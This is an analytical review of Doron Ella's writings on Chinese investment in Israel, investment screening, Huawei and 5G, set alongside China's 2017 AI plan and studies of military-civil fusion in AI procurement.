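# Doron Ella on China's AI strategy and technological self-reliance

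## Who is Doron Ella, and what have they written about China's technology ambitions?

Doron Ella is an Israeli scholar of international relations who specialises in China's foreign policy and has lectured at the University of Haifa since 2022. From 2016 to 2022, Ella was a researcher in the China programme of the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a research institute in Tel Aviv. Its short analyses, the INSS Insights, often end with advice to the Israeli government. Ella's work addresses China's technology ambitions indirectly, mostly through Chinese investment abroad. Two joint papers address them through China's internet law and the 5G networks of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer. Searches in English and Hebrew found no text by Ella on artificial intelligence (AI).

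Ella's academic training focused on how China behaves in international bodies. According to the CV on the University of Haifa website, Ella earned two degrees from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, spent a year at Peking University in 2013–2014, and completed a doctorate at the Hebrew University in February 2020. The dissertation was titled "Categorization in International Organizations: China in the International Institutional Order". Ella's journal articles are on closely related subjects. One is about China and the UN climate convention (2017), and another compares the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank (2021). Ella held fellowships in Toronto and Jerusalem after the doctorate, and since 2021 has also written a regular column on China's foreign policy for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz.

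Ella's peer-reviewed work is about institutions, and most of the writing that touches on technology is policy writing for Israeli readers. That affects how far readers can rely on it. The 5G paper, for instance, is four pages long and relies heavily on press reports and official statements.

### The writings that bear on technology

In order of date, with the authorship of each:

- April 2017, joint: Kanner and Ella (2017), in *China's New Cybersecurity Law*, set out what the law would demand of foreign technology companies in China.
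- 2018, Ella alone: an article on the decisions of that year's National People's Congress, China's legislature, and what they meant for Israel.
- 2019, Ella alone: a chapter on the regulation of foreign investments and acquisitions, with China as the case study.
- 2019, joint with Tal Henig-Hadar, in Hebrew: an article on Chinese information warfare and the "Three Warfares", a military doctrine that covers public opinion, psychology and law.
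- July 2019, joint: Segev, Ella and Orion (2019), in *My Way or the Huawei?*, analysed the US-China race over 5G and Israel's place in it.
- 2020, Ella alone, in Hebrew: an article on intelligence and foreign direct investment, again with China as the case.
- 2021, Ella alone: an INSS publication on Chinese investments in Israel.
- 2022, joint with Mark Manger, the sponsor of Ella's Toronto fellowship: a working paper on investment screening (government review of foreign investments and takeovers for risks to national security) "at the forefront of technology".
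- In preparation in 2022, joint with Amit Sheniak: a working paper on how China extends its data and cybersecurity policy beyond its borders.

Ella was the sole author of the investment texts of 2019, 2020 and 2021. Ella and Manger wrote the 2022 working paper on screening together. The cybersecurity and 5G papers are also co-written, and neither shows who wrote which part, so their arguments are attributable to all the coauthors.

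The most useful statement on technological self-reliance in the list is from the earliest paper, in which Kanner and Ella wrote that the Chinese government sees dependence on foreign technology as a potential threat to national security and therefore wants to upgrade its own cyber capabilities against Western competitors. The paper came out in April 2017, three months before China issued its national AI plan. Neither this paper nor the one on 5G mentions AI.

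The list is not very complete. The CV dates from about 2022. The Hebrew profile at the University of Haifa runs to 2024 and adds cybersecurity and standardisation to Ella's research fields, but it lists no publication on AI. Machine learning appears on the CV as a statistical method that Ella uses. Both lists omit the INSS Insights, so they lack the cybersecurity and 5G papers. They also lack two papers on Egypt: Winter and Ella's *The Protests in Egypt* and another on the appeal of the Chinese development model there. Neither list includes the Haaretz columns, and both end before January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released the model that brought Chinese AI to wide attention abroad. Ella could well have written a column about chips or DeepSeek.

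INSS has published work on Chinese AI by other writers. Sobelman and Genkin (2025), in *The Temptation of Chinese AI*, warned Israel against being dazzled by DeepSeek. Vaknin (2026), in *WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order*, described a Chinese strategy of open models, low costs and cooperation with the Global South. Both papers came out after Ella had left the institute, and neither is evidence of what Ella thinks. Any account of Ella's position on AI has to rely on inference from Ella's writing on investment, cyber law and 5G, and such inference is much weaker evidence than a quotation.

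### The Chinese plans and policies

China's technology ambitions rest on two published plans, each with target dates, and two standing policies that have no end date.

The older plan is Made in China 2025, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in 2015. It aims to raise domestic capability in ten advanced manufacturing sectors, including robotics, aerospace and new-energy vehicles. The planners wanted China to assemble more of these goods and also to make the valuable parts inside them, and set a goal of producing 70 per cent of core components and basic materials at home by 2025.

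That goal is part of a broader policy of technological self-reliance, which means making core technologies, above all chips and basic software, without depending on foreign suppliers. The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* (2025) traces an accelerating push for self-reliance in chip design and production over the past decade. US export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and related technology to China, made that push more urgent. The policy is now central to China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030 and is, as DigiChina's *Forum* points out, the first since those controls began. The planners call for China to "develop high-performance artificial intelligence chips and high-availability basic software stacks", in the translation quoted by The Strategist, an Australian commentary site. Chinese AI researchers quoted there name the lack of advanced chip-making machines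 as a key hurdle. A country that designs its own chips still depends on foreign suppliers if it cannot build the machines that make them, so self-reliance has to extend several steps back along the supply chain.

The second plan is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 AI plan), which the State Council released on 20 July 2017. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) translated it into English in *Full Translation* and fairly called it an "aspirational document". The plan has three dated steps, each with targets for the level of technology and the size of the industry.

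| By | Level of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the advanced level worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall; China the world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

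A trillion yuan was about $148 billion at the exchange rate China Daily (2017) used that December. Caixin Global's headline, *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017), puts world leadership five years too early, since the State Council expected only some technologies and applications to lead by 2025, the plan's middle step.

The targets required the fastest growth before 2020. Caixin Global cited an estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for the core industry in 2017, so the 2020 target meant tenfold growth in three years, or more than doubling every year. The later targets imply growth of about 22 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20 per cent a year from 2025 to 2030. The State Council gave no starting figure, so the first growth rate depends on the accuracy of the market estimate for 2017.

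The plan's targets for the industry's size in yuan are also the easiest to meet without achieving its purpose, because an industry can grow by selling face-recognition cameras or relabelling ordinary software as AI and still remain behind in research. Becoming "world-leading" is harder, and the plan's summary of its three steps includes no measure of it.

The State Council claimed that China led the world in voice and visual recognition and ranked second in the number of AI papers and patents. It also counted China's large stores of data and huge demand for applications as advantages. But it admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, as well as in high-end chips, key equipment and software. It added that the supply of top researchers was "far from meeting demand".

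To close these gaps, the plan combines state direction with commercial choice. No single ministry runs Chinese AI, but the state does more than subsidise a free market. Companies are to choose the technical routes and lead on product standards, while the government is to plan, support, regulate and protect. The State Council also cited the socialist system's ability to concentrate resources on major projects. It ordered a large national research project on basic theory and shared technologies, with existing research programmes arranged around it.

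The 2017 plan is still a reference point. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* treats the "AI Plus" directive of August 2025, which promotes the use of AI across the economy, as a continuation of it. The Strategist reported that when the legislature adopted the new five-year plan in 2026, Zheng Shanjie, the head of China's main economic planning agency, forecast that AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, which is also the figure in the 2017 plan.

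The second standing policy is military-civil fusion, the movement of technology, people and money between civilian firms or universities and the armed forces. The policy, which Creemers and colleagues translate as "military-civilian integration", has its own section in the 2017 AI plan. The State Council asks there for regular channels of communication among research institutes, universities, companies and the defence industry. It wants AI to support command and decision-making, defence equipment and "military deduction", which roughly means simulating how a campaign would unfold. It also wants civilian researchers to join major defence projects and AI from the defence sector to be put to civilian use. Common technical standards and shared research platforms would make the exchange easier in both directions.

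The section is only a paragraph long and, unlike the industry targets, has no budget, deadline or quota. It is good evidence that Chinese leaders want civilian AI to serve the military, but the text of a plan cannot show how much technology has moved from civilian to military use.

China's AI plan and Made in China 2025 overlap in manufacturing. In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology followed July's AI plan with a more practical one for 2018 to 2020. Triolo and Kania write in *Translation* that it contained some concrete metrics for judging progress. Lu Chuncong, of a think tank affiliated with the ministry, told China Daily that the July plan concentrated on technological breakthroughs, while the ministry's plan dealt with bringing AI into other industries and using it to advance Made in China 2025. AI was meant to make factories smarter, and those factories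 could eventually produce some of the hardware that AI needs.

In 2017 the State Council listed chips and basic software as weaknesses, and foreign suppliers could withhold both. If Chinese companies train their models on American chips, military projects that use those models also depend indirectly on those chips. Military-civil fusion therefore gives Beijing another reason to want self-reliance in chips, and it gives Washington a reason to restrict exports to companies that look purely commercial.

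The State Council's 2017 AI plan also promoted open-source sharing and global research cooperation, and sought to recruit leading foreign scientists, partly through the existing "Thousand Talents" scheme. It encouraged Chinese AI companies to expand through overseas mergers, acquisitions and equity investments, as Caixin Global reported. Such deals can support self-reliance, because buying a foreign company that makes a key component is one way to stop depending on foreigners for it. However, other governments can block a takeover through investment screening. Ella's single-authored work comes closest to China's technology ambitions when it deals with foreign acquisitions and the rules that govern them.

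## How does Ella explain the Chinese state's role in acquiring technology?

Ella's most direct comment on China's AI policy is one paragraph in *Regulation of Foreign Investments and Acquisitions*, a chapter that INSS published in August 2019. Ella cites the 2017 AI plan and writes that China is putting large sums into local companies working on AI, robotics, cloud computing, big data and facial recognition, and is encouraging them to buy companies abroad to expand the country's knowledge base. Ella also reports, without endorsing or disputing it, a warning from senior figures in the American tech industry that China, with massive state investment, would overtake the United States in advanced AI within five years.

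Ella gives more detail on chips, describing $150 billion in subsidies for the local industry, takeovers of specialist companies, the hiring of foreign engineers (mainly from Taiwan) and "massive industrial espionage". The Israeli company Alma Lasers is a poor example of a takeover, because Ella lists it among the deals under medical technology, with semiconductors in brackets.

Ella comes closest to discussing self-reliance in *Chinese Investments in Israel* (2021). Ella writes that Made in China 2025 aims to bring China "technological independence" in fields such as software and chips, and eventually global leadership. According to the 2019 chapter, foreign purchases serve that aim because China builds its own knowledge base as its companies adapt the technology to their market, which gives the seller's country a new competitor.

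### Direction from the top

Two earlier texts on Chinese politics deal with the leadership that sets these goals. In *China at the Dawn of a New Era?*, Ella, Lavi and Orion (2017) reported on the Communist Party congress of October 2017. The paper came out four months after the 2017 AI plan but does not mention it. They reported that President Xi Jinping's speech set goals of "socialist modernization" by 2035 and world-class armed forces by 2050. They also wrote that the military would meet its modernisation goals by 2025, which appears to be an error, since Xi's published speech gives 2035.

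Xi ruled out any political reform that would change the nature of the regime. By Ella and colleagues' count, 14 of the 25 members of the new Politburo, the party's leading body, were apparently Xi's supporters. Xi also promised to open China's markets further to foreign investors, but Ella and colleagues expressed doubt, adding "if it indeed materializes". Western researchers already suspected that Xi meant to stay beyond the usual two terms. The three authors called that conclusion premature, four months before China's legislature abolished the two-term limit.

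In INSS's *Strategic Assessment* (2018), Ella wrote that after that decision, ministries would carry out Xi's policies more precisely and Chinese planning, already long-term, would reach further ahead. Ella also gave the opposing argument that officials would need unusual courage to question Xi's policies, which would make bad decisions harder to correct.

The same session of the legislature took powers away from the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency nicknamed the "little cabinet". Critics blamed the agency, which was responsible for industrial policy, for letting the steel industry produce far too much. In this account the Chinese state is powerful but not especially well coordinated, and Ella advised Israeli ministries to reassess whom they should talk to. The agency remained important, though. Its head, Zheng Shanjie, forecast the size of China's AI industries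 in 2026.

Ella's 2018 essay discusses the armed forces only briefly. China was raising its defence budget by 8.1 per cent, to about $174.5 billion, while the US administration was asking Congress for about $716 billion. China had also cut 300,000 soldiers, leaving two million, as it moved towards a smaller and better-equipped force. Its arms exports grew 6.5-fold between 2000 and 2015. Ella worried that Iran and Syria would buy more advanced weapons, and that Chinese manufacturers would take customers from Israel's arms exporters.

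Ella had the same worry about civilian technology. The two economies had complemented each other, with Israel supplying inventions and China supplying capital, factories and a huge market, but Made in China 2025 could turn China into a "strategic competitor". As evidence, Ella cited China's rise from 25th to 22nd place on the Global Innovation Index between 2016 and 2017. But Israel rose from 21st to 17th over the same period, so its lead grew by one place.

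Ella's argument about chips is better. The Trump administration had blocked several Chinese purchases of American chip companies, so Ella wrote that Chinese investors were looking elsewhere, including in Israel. If that is right, when a country tightens its rules on foreign investment, more Chinese buyers will turn to countries that haven't done so.

### Who the buyers are

In the 2019 chapter, Ella gives four reasons for supervising Chinese purchases in Israel: the Communist Party's influence over companies, China's ambition to become a technological rival, its use of economic power for political ends, and Israel's reliance on the United States. Ella's examples of political pressure include Greece, which vetoed an EU statement criticising China's human rights record after a Chinese state-owned company had bought control of the port of Piraeus.

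The party's influence matters most for technology. State-owned companies can borrow from state banks on a scale their competitors cannot match. Private companies are less independent than they look, because more than 70 per cent of them had party cells in 2017, according to official figures. Ella concludes that "there is not a clear distinction between private and governmental".

This is good evidence that the party is present in private companies, but much weaker evidence that it chooses what they buy. Ella says only that private companies' activity abroad "sometimes" follows the goals of the five-year plans. The companies are also hard to classify. In the chapter's list of deals, Fosun, a private conglomerate, is "hybrid" in one row and "state owned" in another. By 2021 Ella was more careful, and cited "US assessments" for the view that every Chinese company has some connection to the state.

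The best evidence is the database Ella built for the 2021 report. It covers 463 Chinese investments and acquisitions in Israel from 2002 to 2020. The deals with disclosed prices were worth $19.4 billion in total. The breakdown by investor type leaves out two deals.

| Type of Chinese investor | Deals | Disclosed value |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 22 | $10.2 billion |
| Private companies | 83 | $6.6 billion |
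| Venture capital funds | 305 | $1.5 billion |
| Listed companies | 51 | $1.1 billion |

State-owned companies made about 5 per cent of the deals but supplied more than half of the money. Very little of that money went into advanced technology. About $9.5 billion of the $10.2 billion went to infrastructure ($5.9 billion), the agrochemicals company Adama ($2.4 billion) and the dairy company Tnuva ($1.2 billion). Of the 463 deals, 449 were in technology, and these came mainly from venture capital funds and private companies.

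The Chinese state's role in acquiring technology in Israel was mostly indirect. It published plans, encouraged companies to go abroad and controlled how much money could leave China. Ella mentions the claim that venture capital funds carry Chinese money, and some influence, into sectors otherwise closed to it. This is possible, but the database cannot show it.

The value of the technology deals is also a poor guide to their strategic importance. Of the $9.1 billion disclosed, $4.4 billion was spent on Playtika, which makes mobile games. Only 131 of the 449 deals had a public price, and chip companies were among the most secretive. The 39 chip deals probably matter more to self-reliance than Playtika does.

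Many of the earlier deals were small stakes. In the list attached to the 2019 chapter, more than a quarter of the entries belong to one Hong Kong fund, Horizons Ventures. It invested in the navigation app Waze, which Google later bought, and the mobile software company Onavo, which Facebook later bought. Deals like these are Chinese investments in Israeli technology, but they did little to move technology to China.

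Ella also overstates the role of Made in China 2025 in the acquisitions. According to the 2021 report, Chinese investment abroad grew by 32 per cent between 2007 and 2017, against a global average of 7 per cent, and the Chinese government promoted this increase after announcing the plan. But the plan dates from 2015, eight years into that period. The older "Go Global" policy, which Ella also mentions, fits the timing better, as do the commercial motives Ella lists: companies had foreign currency to spend, wanted international brands and needed a way around trade barriers.

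The later decline in Chinese deals in Israel is better evidence of state control. Ella attributes the fall after 2018 to Beijing's restrictions on capital outflows and the party's closer supervision of foreign acquisitions, as well as to the pandemic and American pressure. Beijing could clearly hold companies back, but that is easier than choosing the right technologies for them to buy.

### The case of Toga Networks

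Toga Networks, an Israeli developer of communications chips, is Ella's clearest example of how know-how might leave a country. Huawei secretly bought the company in 2010, a year after its founding. It later said it had kept the purchase secret to protect its relations with customers in Arab countries. Huawei turned Toga into its Israeli development centre and recruited experienced engineers and software architects on terms generous even for the tech industry. When Ella wrote the chapter, more than 200 Israelis and Chinese worked there.

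Other Israeli companies complained that Toga was poaching their senior staff. They said the resulting intellectual property ended up in China, where local engineers developed it further, whereas Western companies often promised to keep their development centres in Israel. Security was also a concern because many employees at such companies had served in army intelligence units and knew the army's technological tools. No Israeli agency was responsible for reviewing this kind of purchase.

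Ella writes that Huawei admitted the purchase six years later, which would be 2016, but the newspaper article in the notes is from May 2012. The evidence is also thin, consisting of press reports and complaints from competitors, who had reasons to resent a rival that paid better. Ella names no technology that reached China and no order from the Chinese government. A review could have stopped the sale, but Huawei could then have opened its own office in Israel and hired the same engineers.

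### Screening and its cost

Ella proposes investment screening as a response. The 2019 chapter compares the screening systems of four countries, whose rules at the time were roughly as follows.

| Country | Who decides | What leads to a review | State-owned buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Finance minister, with advice from a review board | A stake of at least 20 per cent in a company worth over $252 million; farmland over $15 million | Lower thresholds and stricter criteria |
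| United States | President, with advice from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) | A possible threat to national security, or foreign control of strategic assets | Longer investigation if they could gain control of essential assets |
| Canada | Industry minister, or the cabinet in security cases | A company worth over $600 million; any deal that could threaten national security | Threshold of $354 million |
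| Germany | Economics ministry, with government approval | A buyer from outside the EU taking over 25 per cent, if security or public order is at risk | No special rule mentioned |

These powers can extend to purchases of foreign companies. In 2016 a Chinese investment fund, Fujian Grand Chip, tried to buy the German chip company Aixtron for about $670 million. CFIUS could examine the deal because Aixtron had branches in the United States. It advised President Obama to block the purchase, and he did so on the grounds that Aixtron's products had military uses.

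Israel had nothing comparable. Its insurance regulator stopped Chinese bids for two large insurers, Phoenix and Clal, over the buyers' finances and corporate structure, but Chinese purchases of civilian chip or cybersecurity firms faced no equivalent check. In January 2016 a committee led by the Defence Ministry's export control agency drafted an order for special supervision of sales of cyber companies. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu cancelled it after the industry protested.

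Chinese investment in Israeli high-tech companies grew from $232 million in 2013 to $596 million in 2017. In *Israel-China Ties*, Lavi and Ella (2018) agreed with the Foreign Ministry that economic ties with China were good for Israel, and with its critics that the investments needed closer scrutiny. They proposed deciding in advance which assets were not for sale. They also wanted reviewers to look at everything an investor already owned, because Chinese companies tend to expand beyond their original business.

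In the 2019 chapter, Ella proposed that a committee drawn from several ministries advise the existing regulators, though its advice would not necessarily be binding. The committee would treat all countries alike and publish clear criteria, so that Chinese companies would know how they would be assessed and Beijing would have less reason to complain of discrimination.

The Israeli cabinet set up an advisory committee in October 2019, largely because of American pressure. *A Regulatory Mechanism to Oversee Foreign Investment in Israel* (Ella, 2019) describes a dispute between the security agencies, which feared foreign influence and damage to relations with Washington, and the Treasury, which feared that strict rules would scare off investors and even drive talented people abroad. The resulting committee was weak, with no investment law behind it, and regulators could choose whether to consult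 it.

The committee also had no say over high-tech. Ella lists AI, cybersecurity, big data and robotics as civilian technologies that also have military uses. The new system therefore excluded the sector where Ella's argument about Chinese ambitions applies most. Even so, Ella did not call for a general review of high-tech deals. Ella recommended that Israel "explore ways to manage risk" in the sector and avoid obstructing investment that the economy needs, because the economy is "itself a fundamental pillar of its national security".

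That is a sensible way to frame the problem, but it does not settle how strict the rules should be. Ella's investment papers for INSS contain no estimate of how much investment Israel would lose because of screening, or of what it would lose if a sensitive company changed hands. Without such estimates, the Treasury and the security agencies can each claim that their preferred balance is right.

Some of the recommendations also fit Ella's own data badly. Ella suggested a lower threshold for reviewing companies that foreign governments control. In Israel that would have applied mostly to ports, railways and power stations, because the technology deals came from private investors. A minimum deal size, which Ella had suggested in the chapter, would have missed many start-up investments of a few million dollars. Ella's 2021 advice was better aimed, proposing to add chips and parts of the software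 and life sciences industries to the sectors the committee covers, partly to build trust with the Americans.

A committee also needs to know who is behind a bid. In the 2020 Hebrew article *מודיעין והשקעות זרות* ("Intelligence and Foreign Investments"), Ella argued that Israel urgently needed a system for giving the committee relevant intelligence in real time. Ella has since studied screening in academic work, in the 2022 working paper with Mark Manger.

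In 2021 Ella warned that two years of decline were not enough to show that Chinese investment in Israel had stalled. Investment continued to fall, from $1.63 billion in 2020 to only about $39 million in 2023, according to Fadlon and Ben Tzur (2026) in *Trends in Chinese Investment in Israel*, another INSS paper. It recovered to about $800 million in 2024, but about $700 million of that came from one deal, in which Playtika, by then Chinese-owned, bought another games company. In the available data, the number of deals fell from 76 in 2018 to five in 2025.

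Screening cannot explain the start of this decline, because the number of deals had already dropped to 40 in 2019 and the cabinet approved the committee only in October of that year. Fadlon and Ben Tzur list screening among the causes of the longer fall, along with American pressure, more cautious investment by Beijing, the pandemic and the war that began in October 2023. Chinese state-owned companies have almost stopped investing directly in Israel. Fadlon and Ben Tzur think the main risks now come from dependence on Chinese suppliers and from the transfer of knowledge and information through ordinary business, so they recommend cybersecurity checks on suppliers and better data protection alongside investment screening.

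## What does Ella say about military use and the contest with the United States?

The joint paper of July 2019 on 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, already dealt with dependence on Chinese suppliers. In it, Segev and colleagues explain why the United States was trying to keep Huawei out of other countries' networks, and advise Israel on how to respond.

The three authors argue that Washington treats its technological lead as a primary interest because its military, economic, scientific and political strength all depend on it. Losing the lead in one important technology would therefore weaken the United States in several ways at once. 5G was a pressing case because some Chinese products were more advanced than any American ones. The authors conclude that Washington wants to "delay and even prevent" Chinese leadership in any technology it considers strategic, which goes well beyond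 stopping espionage. If they are right, Huawei could not have satisfied Washington just by making its equipment safer.

The main security allegation came from an April 2019 Pentagon report, which described backdoors (hidden ways into a device) and other weaknesses in equipment around the world. It linked many of them to Chinese intelligence agencies, which were apparently pressing companies for information about "domestic users". Segev and colleagues also cite China's 2017 cybersecurity law and reports that the United States had proof that the Chinese security establishment had funded Huawei. China denied the allegations. Segev and colleagues describe Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, as connected with the Communist Party and "possibly the country's military".

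This is weak evidence of spying abroad. The Pentagon passage appears to concern users inside China, and the law, as the paper describes it, imposes requirements on foreign companies operating there. Both suggest that Beijing can put pressure on companies, but neither shows that Huawei handed over a foreign customer's data. Still, a government choosing a network has to consider what Beijing could make the supplier do ten years from now, so a clean record to date is only limited reassurance.

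American policy was also inconsistent. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying a listed firm without special permission. Companies including Google, Vodafone and Panasonic said they would freeze or limit their dealings with Huawei, but Intel and Micron reportedly kept selling to it by labelling products as made outside the United States. In late June President Trump said he would lift the restriction, except for technology that threatened national security. Something similar had happened to ZTE the year before. According to Ella, Washington imposed a ban of about seven years on trade with the company over its dealings with Iran and North Korea, and about three months later Trump replaced the ban with a fine and American supervision.

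The United States warned South Korea that if it installed Huawei's 5G equipment, Washington could not share intelligence with it or help with its security against North Korea. Germany received a similar warning. Australia and Japan banned Chinese equipment, Canada and New Zealand had not decided, and Britain reportedly allowed it outside the core of the network. Despite the US pressure, Huawei had signed 50 contracts in 30 countries by June 2019.

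Segev and colleagues inferred from this "a possible trend" of American efforts to decouple, or separate, the US and Chinese technology sectors. They expected two communications standards, one led by Huawei and ZTE and the other by Western companies such as Nokia and Ericsson. The word "standards" is misleading, because all four companies built to the same international 5G specifications. The paper's evidence is about bans and contracts, so it supports a forecast of two groups of suppliers much better than a forecast of two incompatible technologies.

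### The advice to Israel

The paper advised that Israel "has but to comply" with the United States on 5G, while developing trade and investment with China in fields without serious risks. Trump had reportedly told Prime Minister Netanyahu in March 2019 that a Huawei or ZTE network could lead to less security cooperation and less aid.

Israel had to change little to comply. Israeli media had reported that the Shin Bet, the internal security service, already kept Chinese companies from building communications infrastructure, and that Israeli operators avoided Chinese components. Segev and colleagues therefore called the case "relatively simple". They wanted Israel to state its policy publicly and explain it to Beijing respectfully, as it had done with its refusal to sell China arms. That refusal also began with American pressure, which led Israel to cancel the sale of the Phalcon, an airborne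 radar system, to China in 2000.

Deciding which fields are low-risk is harder, and Ella does not identify them in the paper. In the 2021 report, he counted about 12 Chinese deals a year in Israeli software and IT and between four and seven in chips, and noted that Washington sees such deals "more broadly in the context of national security than does Israel". The report's trade figures also show how hard it is to separate Israel's ties with China from its ties with the United States. Electronic components made up 51 per cent of Israeli exports to China in 2015–2018, and Intel, an American company, accounted for over 80 per cent of those components. So at least two-fifths of Israel's exports to China came from Intel, which was mostly sending chips there for testing and assembly.

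American influence can also be hard to prove. In May 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo visited Israel and warned against Chinese investment in critical infrastructure, days before the decision on a large desalination plant, Sorek 2. The Hong Kong bidder lost, and Ella reports that the Israeli government said the winner had offered a better price, while the media called the decision a capitulation. Ella also suggests that Chinese companies may have stayed out of some tenders because they expected American opposition.

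### The 2020 interview

*U.S. or China* (Vidal, 2020), an article for the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, quotes Ella and Segev separately, which helps to tell their views apart. Ella describes a struggle over "who will set the international standards for the future of communications technology". Ella says mobile networks matter so much because they influence other kinds of data transfer, "from military considerations to AI-powered data analysis".

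Ella does not explain the connection to AI beyond half a sentence in a newspaper. One plausible interpretation is that armies and AI systems both need to move large amounts of data quickly, so whoever builds the networks gains some influence over both.

Ella also says that the United States had enjoyed "undisputed superiority" until then and that everyone had to follow its standard. This is wrong for mobile phones, because most of the world adopted GSM, a European standard, for second-generation networks.

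Segev made the article's best-known forecast, of a "bi-polar world with two technologies controlled by two superpowers". Ella says only that both governments know their trade war will continue until they settle the 5G question, which leaves open the possibility of a settlement. Segev now thought decoupling in 5G was unavoidable, though a year earlier Segev, Ella and Orion had described it as a possible trend.

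Segev's own figures show that American pressure had achieved little by then. Huawei had 91 contracts in May 2020, about 80 per cent more than in June 2019, and ZTE had 46. Ericsson had 93 and Nokia 73, which put the two European companies ahead by 166 to 137. Contracts vary in size, so this is only a rough comparison. None of the four main suppliers was American, and Washington was asking its allies to buy from Swedish and Finnish companies.

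### Ella on military use

Ella's own writing on military use is brief and mostly reports American fears. In the 2019 chapter on foreign investment, Ella writes that "some in the United States" claim China is adapting civilian technologies for military and security purposes. The examples are facial recognition to track citizens, data analysis to forecast political protests, and robotics and AI for unmanned military vehicles and aircraft. Only the last is military, since the first two are domestic policing, which is serious but is little evidence of China's strength in a war.

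In the 2021 report, Ella similarly writes that Washington worries about Chinese investment in Israeli chips, software and communications because these could help China's development, "including in the military sphere". Ella remarks in the 2019 chapter that it has become harder to tell civilian technology apart from its military uses, which is the nearest thing to a general claim in Ella's own voice.

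Neither text mentions Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion by name, nor does the 5G paper. Ella explains why a foreign government might worry about the sale of a chip company to a Chinese buyer, but not how the technology would get from that buyer to the Chinese military.

Two of Ella's INSS colleagues, Galia Lavi and Rotem Nusem, came closer to describing how technology could reach the Chinese military. In INSS's *The Rising Tension between China and Australia* (2019), they discuss a research centre on information and electronics technologies that opened in Australia in 2017. The Chinese partner was China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned company with close ties to the army. Lavi and Nusem feared that joint research on technologies with military uses could help the Chinese armed forces without the Australians intending it.

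### How civilian AI reaches the Chinese armed forces

The best recent evidence comes from the Chinese military's purchases. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the military awarded in 2023 and 2024. They used language models to find the notices and extract the details, and checked a sample by hand.

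The policy's history goes back to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms manufacturers to also make civilian goods, to help the wider economy. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to defence policy. Xi's version is meant to help the army draw on the civilian economy and to make the inefficient defence industry compete for contracts.

Much of this happens through ordinary tenders. The military publishes what it wants, companies and universities bid, and the winner is named in a notice. Most contracts are small, but a winner may later get access to closed tenders, where profit margins can be higher than in the civilian market. Registered military suppliers can also receive subsidies. Ella's account of private companies relies mainly on party influence, but a company may also work for the army because it pays well.

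Altogether 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more.

| Type of supplier | Organisations | Disclosed value of contracts | Average contract | Share of recorded bids won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 63% |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 61% |
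| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 61% |

Companies reporting no state ownership, which the study calls "nontraditional vendors", won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. iFlytek Digital won the most contracts among them, with 20, including one for speech processing and translation and another for a decision-support system. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives reportedly still owned it after the sale.

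Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, shows how people and money move as well as products. Its founder had been a deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested in it. The company sold the army's Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector selling the Chinese military a complete system of this kind.

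Civilian universities also won contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua University seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings, although the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's tracker of Chinese universities rates the university "low risk".

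The military's requests are broader still. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of requests for proposals that the military published in the same two years. They found demand for AI in every domain of warfare, including systems to support commanders' decisions, improve sensors and combine data from different sources. These requests are good evidence of what the military wants, but they don't show whether anyone managed to build it.

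### How well the policy works

The contracts suggest that the army's access to what Chinese technology companies develop is more limited than the word "fusion" implies. State-owned companies made up about 12 per cent of the repeat suppliers but received 63 per cent of the disclosed money. Of the 15 organisations with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defence sector. CETC, the partner in the Australian research centre, had 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned company.

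McFaul and colleagues describe the reforms as a "mixed success". Newer companies still face high barriers, and the state still shields its own companies from competition for major weapons. The similar success rates in the table are weaker evidence of open competition than they look, because each notice lists at most the three most competitive bids.

It is also unclear whether the policy caused the change. China's private technology sector grew enormously in these years, so more private companies would probably have sold to the army anyway. The disclosed contracts total only $535.5 million over two years, while estimates of China's military spending run to several hundred billion dollars a year. But the data leave out classified purchases, and some supposedly private suppliers may have hidden ties to the state. The study is therefore a poor measure of how much AI the army has, though it gives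 a good picture of who sells AI to the army openly.

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, an analysis of 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022, found broad agreement among their writers that AI was developing quickly in Chinese society but slowly in the armed forces. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that adopting military AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Most of the others wanted China to move faster, and measured its progress against the United States. Many worked for military institutes or defence companies, which gave them a reason to stress how far behind China was.

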